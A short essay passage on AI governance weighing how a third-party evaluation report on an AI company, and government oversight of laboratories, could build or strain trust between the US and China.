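Reliable information can also calm a rival. METR's public report on Anthropic gave Chinese officials better evidence about the pace of the company's research than rumours would have, though a suspicious reader could assume the worst about the redacted parts. American government examiners with full access could vouch for such a report, but Chinese officials would then have to decide whether to trust the American government instead of an American company.

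A government that knows its laboratories well also has files that would help a saboteur, and officials who learned that their country was far ahead might decide to continue developing AI. Oversight makes it possible for a government to keep a promise about AI, but doesn't ensure that it will want to make one.
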